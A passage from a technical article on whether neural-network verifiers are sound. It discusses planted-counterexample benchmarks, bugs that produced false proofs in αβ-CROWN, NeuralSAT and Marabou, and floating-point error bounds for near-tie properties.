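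For each random starting input, they pick a point near the edge of the allowed neighbourhood. They train the network to misclassify that point and to resist attacks everywhere else. Each training step reuses the results of up to 300 recent attacks, because a network trained only against the latest one tends to become vulnerable to earlier ones again.

The size of the wrong class's lead strongly affects whether an attack finds a planted counterexample. Ordinary training would make the lead as large as possible, which makes the point easier to find. Zhou and colleagues instead stop increasing the lead once it reaches 0.01. In a test of four settings, this raised the average number of hidden counterexamples from 0.7 to 7.4 out of ten. In the two networks they measured, the planted points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the decision boundary, while the allowed changes were 0.5 and 0.2.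 These counterexamples are therefore close to ties, and gradient searches can easily miss the tiny regions that contain them.

After discarding every planted point that strong attacks could find, they had 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. Three verifiers produced false proofs:

- αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on units, each gave false proofs for all ten planted counterexamples in two networks. Both used a library that assumed a pooling layer, which averages small windows of an image, always moves its window by exactly the window's width. The developers have fixed this bug.
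- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 planted counterexamples in three networks. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the cause is unknown.

The pooling bug also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

Passing the benchmark is only modest evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. The damaged verifiers gave false proofs only when their ranges were shrunk by at least 26% or at least 38% of the new branches were discarded at each step, so a verifier that discarded a third of its new branches would have passed.

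The annual competition has since adopted a version of the benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. In the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and αβ-CROWN gave one. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

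### A tolerance wider than the rounding error

The competition also had to decide how to treat counterexamples that rounding makes doubtful. Earlier editions accepted inputs that slightly missed the required conditions. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one.

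Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the precondition exactly, and a fixed reference program computes the network's scores for that input. If the scores miss the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the limit may still be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

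A near-tie query can include enough slack to avoid this. Let E be a proven limit on the difference between any running score and its exact value, for every admitted input and every order of addition that might occur. The two highest scores can each change by at most E, so the margin can change by at most 2E. Therefore

exact margin > τ + 2E guarantees running margin > τ, and

exact margin ≤ τ − 2E guarantees running margin ≤ τ.

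Between these limits, one has to run the network to find out. For the small network with 32-bit numbers, E is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ if the computer can store the inputs exactly. A proof that the exact margin is always above 0.1000001 therefore guarantees that the running margin is always above 0.1.

E is larger for networks that add many numbers. For a sum of n numbers in any order, a standard limit on the error is

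(n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. If a layer adds 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100, the 32-bit result could be off by up to 0.006. Later layers can magnify the error, so the verifier has to carry it through the network along with its other ranges.

This limit would have exposed even the hardest backdoor to detect. That backdoor sums 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. The formula allows an error of 1,026 for this sum, so a verifier using it could not have ruled out the altered result. A fixed tolerance such as 10⁻⁴ would not have helped, because the backdoor turns a rounding error into a large change in the scores.

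A limit that holds for every order of calculation may be too loose to prove anything about a deep network. It also does not cover software that replaces a convolution with a different formula, as some fast methods do. Szász and colleagues suggest using a deterministic environment and calculating ranges using its exact order, precision and rounding rules. This gives tighter ranges, but the proof is valid only for that environment.

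Measured errors are usually much smaller than the proven limits. *TAO*, a protocol for checking network results across different hardware, combines proven limits with thresholds based on percentiles of measured errors. These thresholds can help detect a wrong result, but errors can exceed a percentile, so it cannot replace E in a proof.

When the condition covers only exact ties (τ = 0), the second guarantee would require a margin of at most −2E, which is impossible because margins are never negative. A tie in exact arithmetic is therefore never certain to be a tie in the running network. A proof that rules out exact ties shows only that every margin is above zero, and rounding can turn a tiny margin into a tie. Ruling out ties in the running network requires an exact margin above 2E, so the condition needs a tolerance anyway.

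At an exact tie found by DeepGlobal, the running margin is at most 2E, so the input is still a near tie for any tolerance of at least 2E. When DeepGlobal instead requires class j to lead class i by a fixed offset e, class j will also score higher than class i in the running network if e is greater than 2E.
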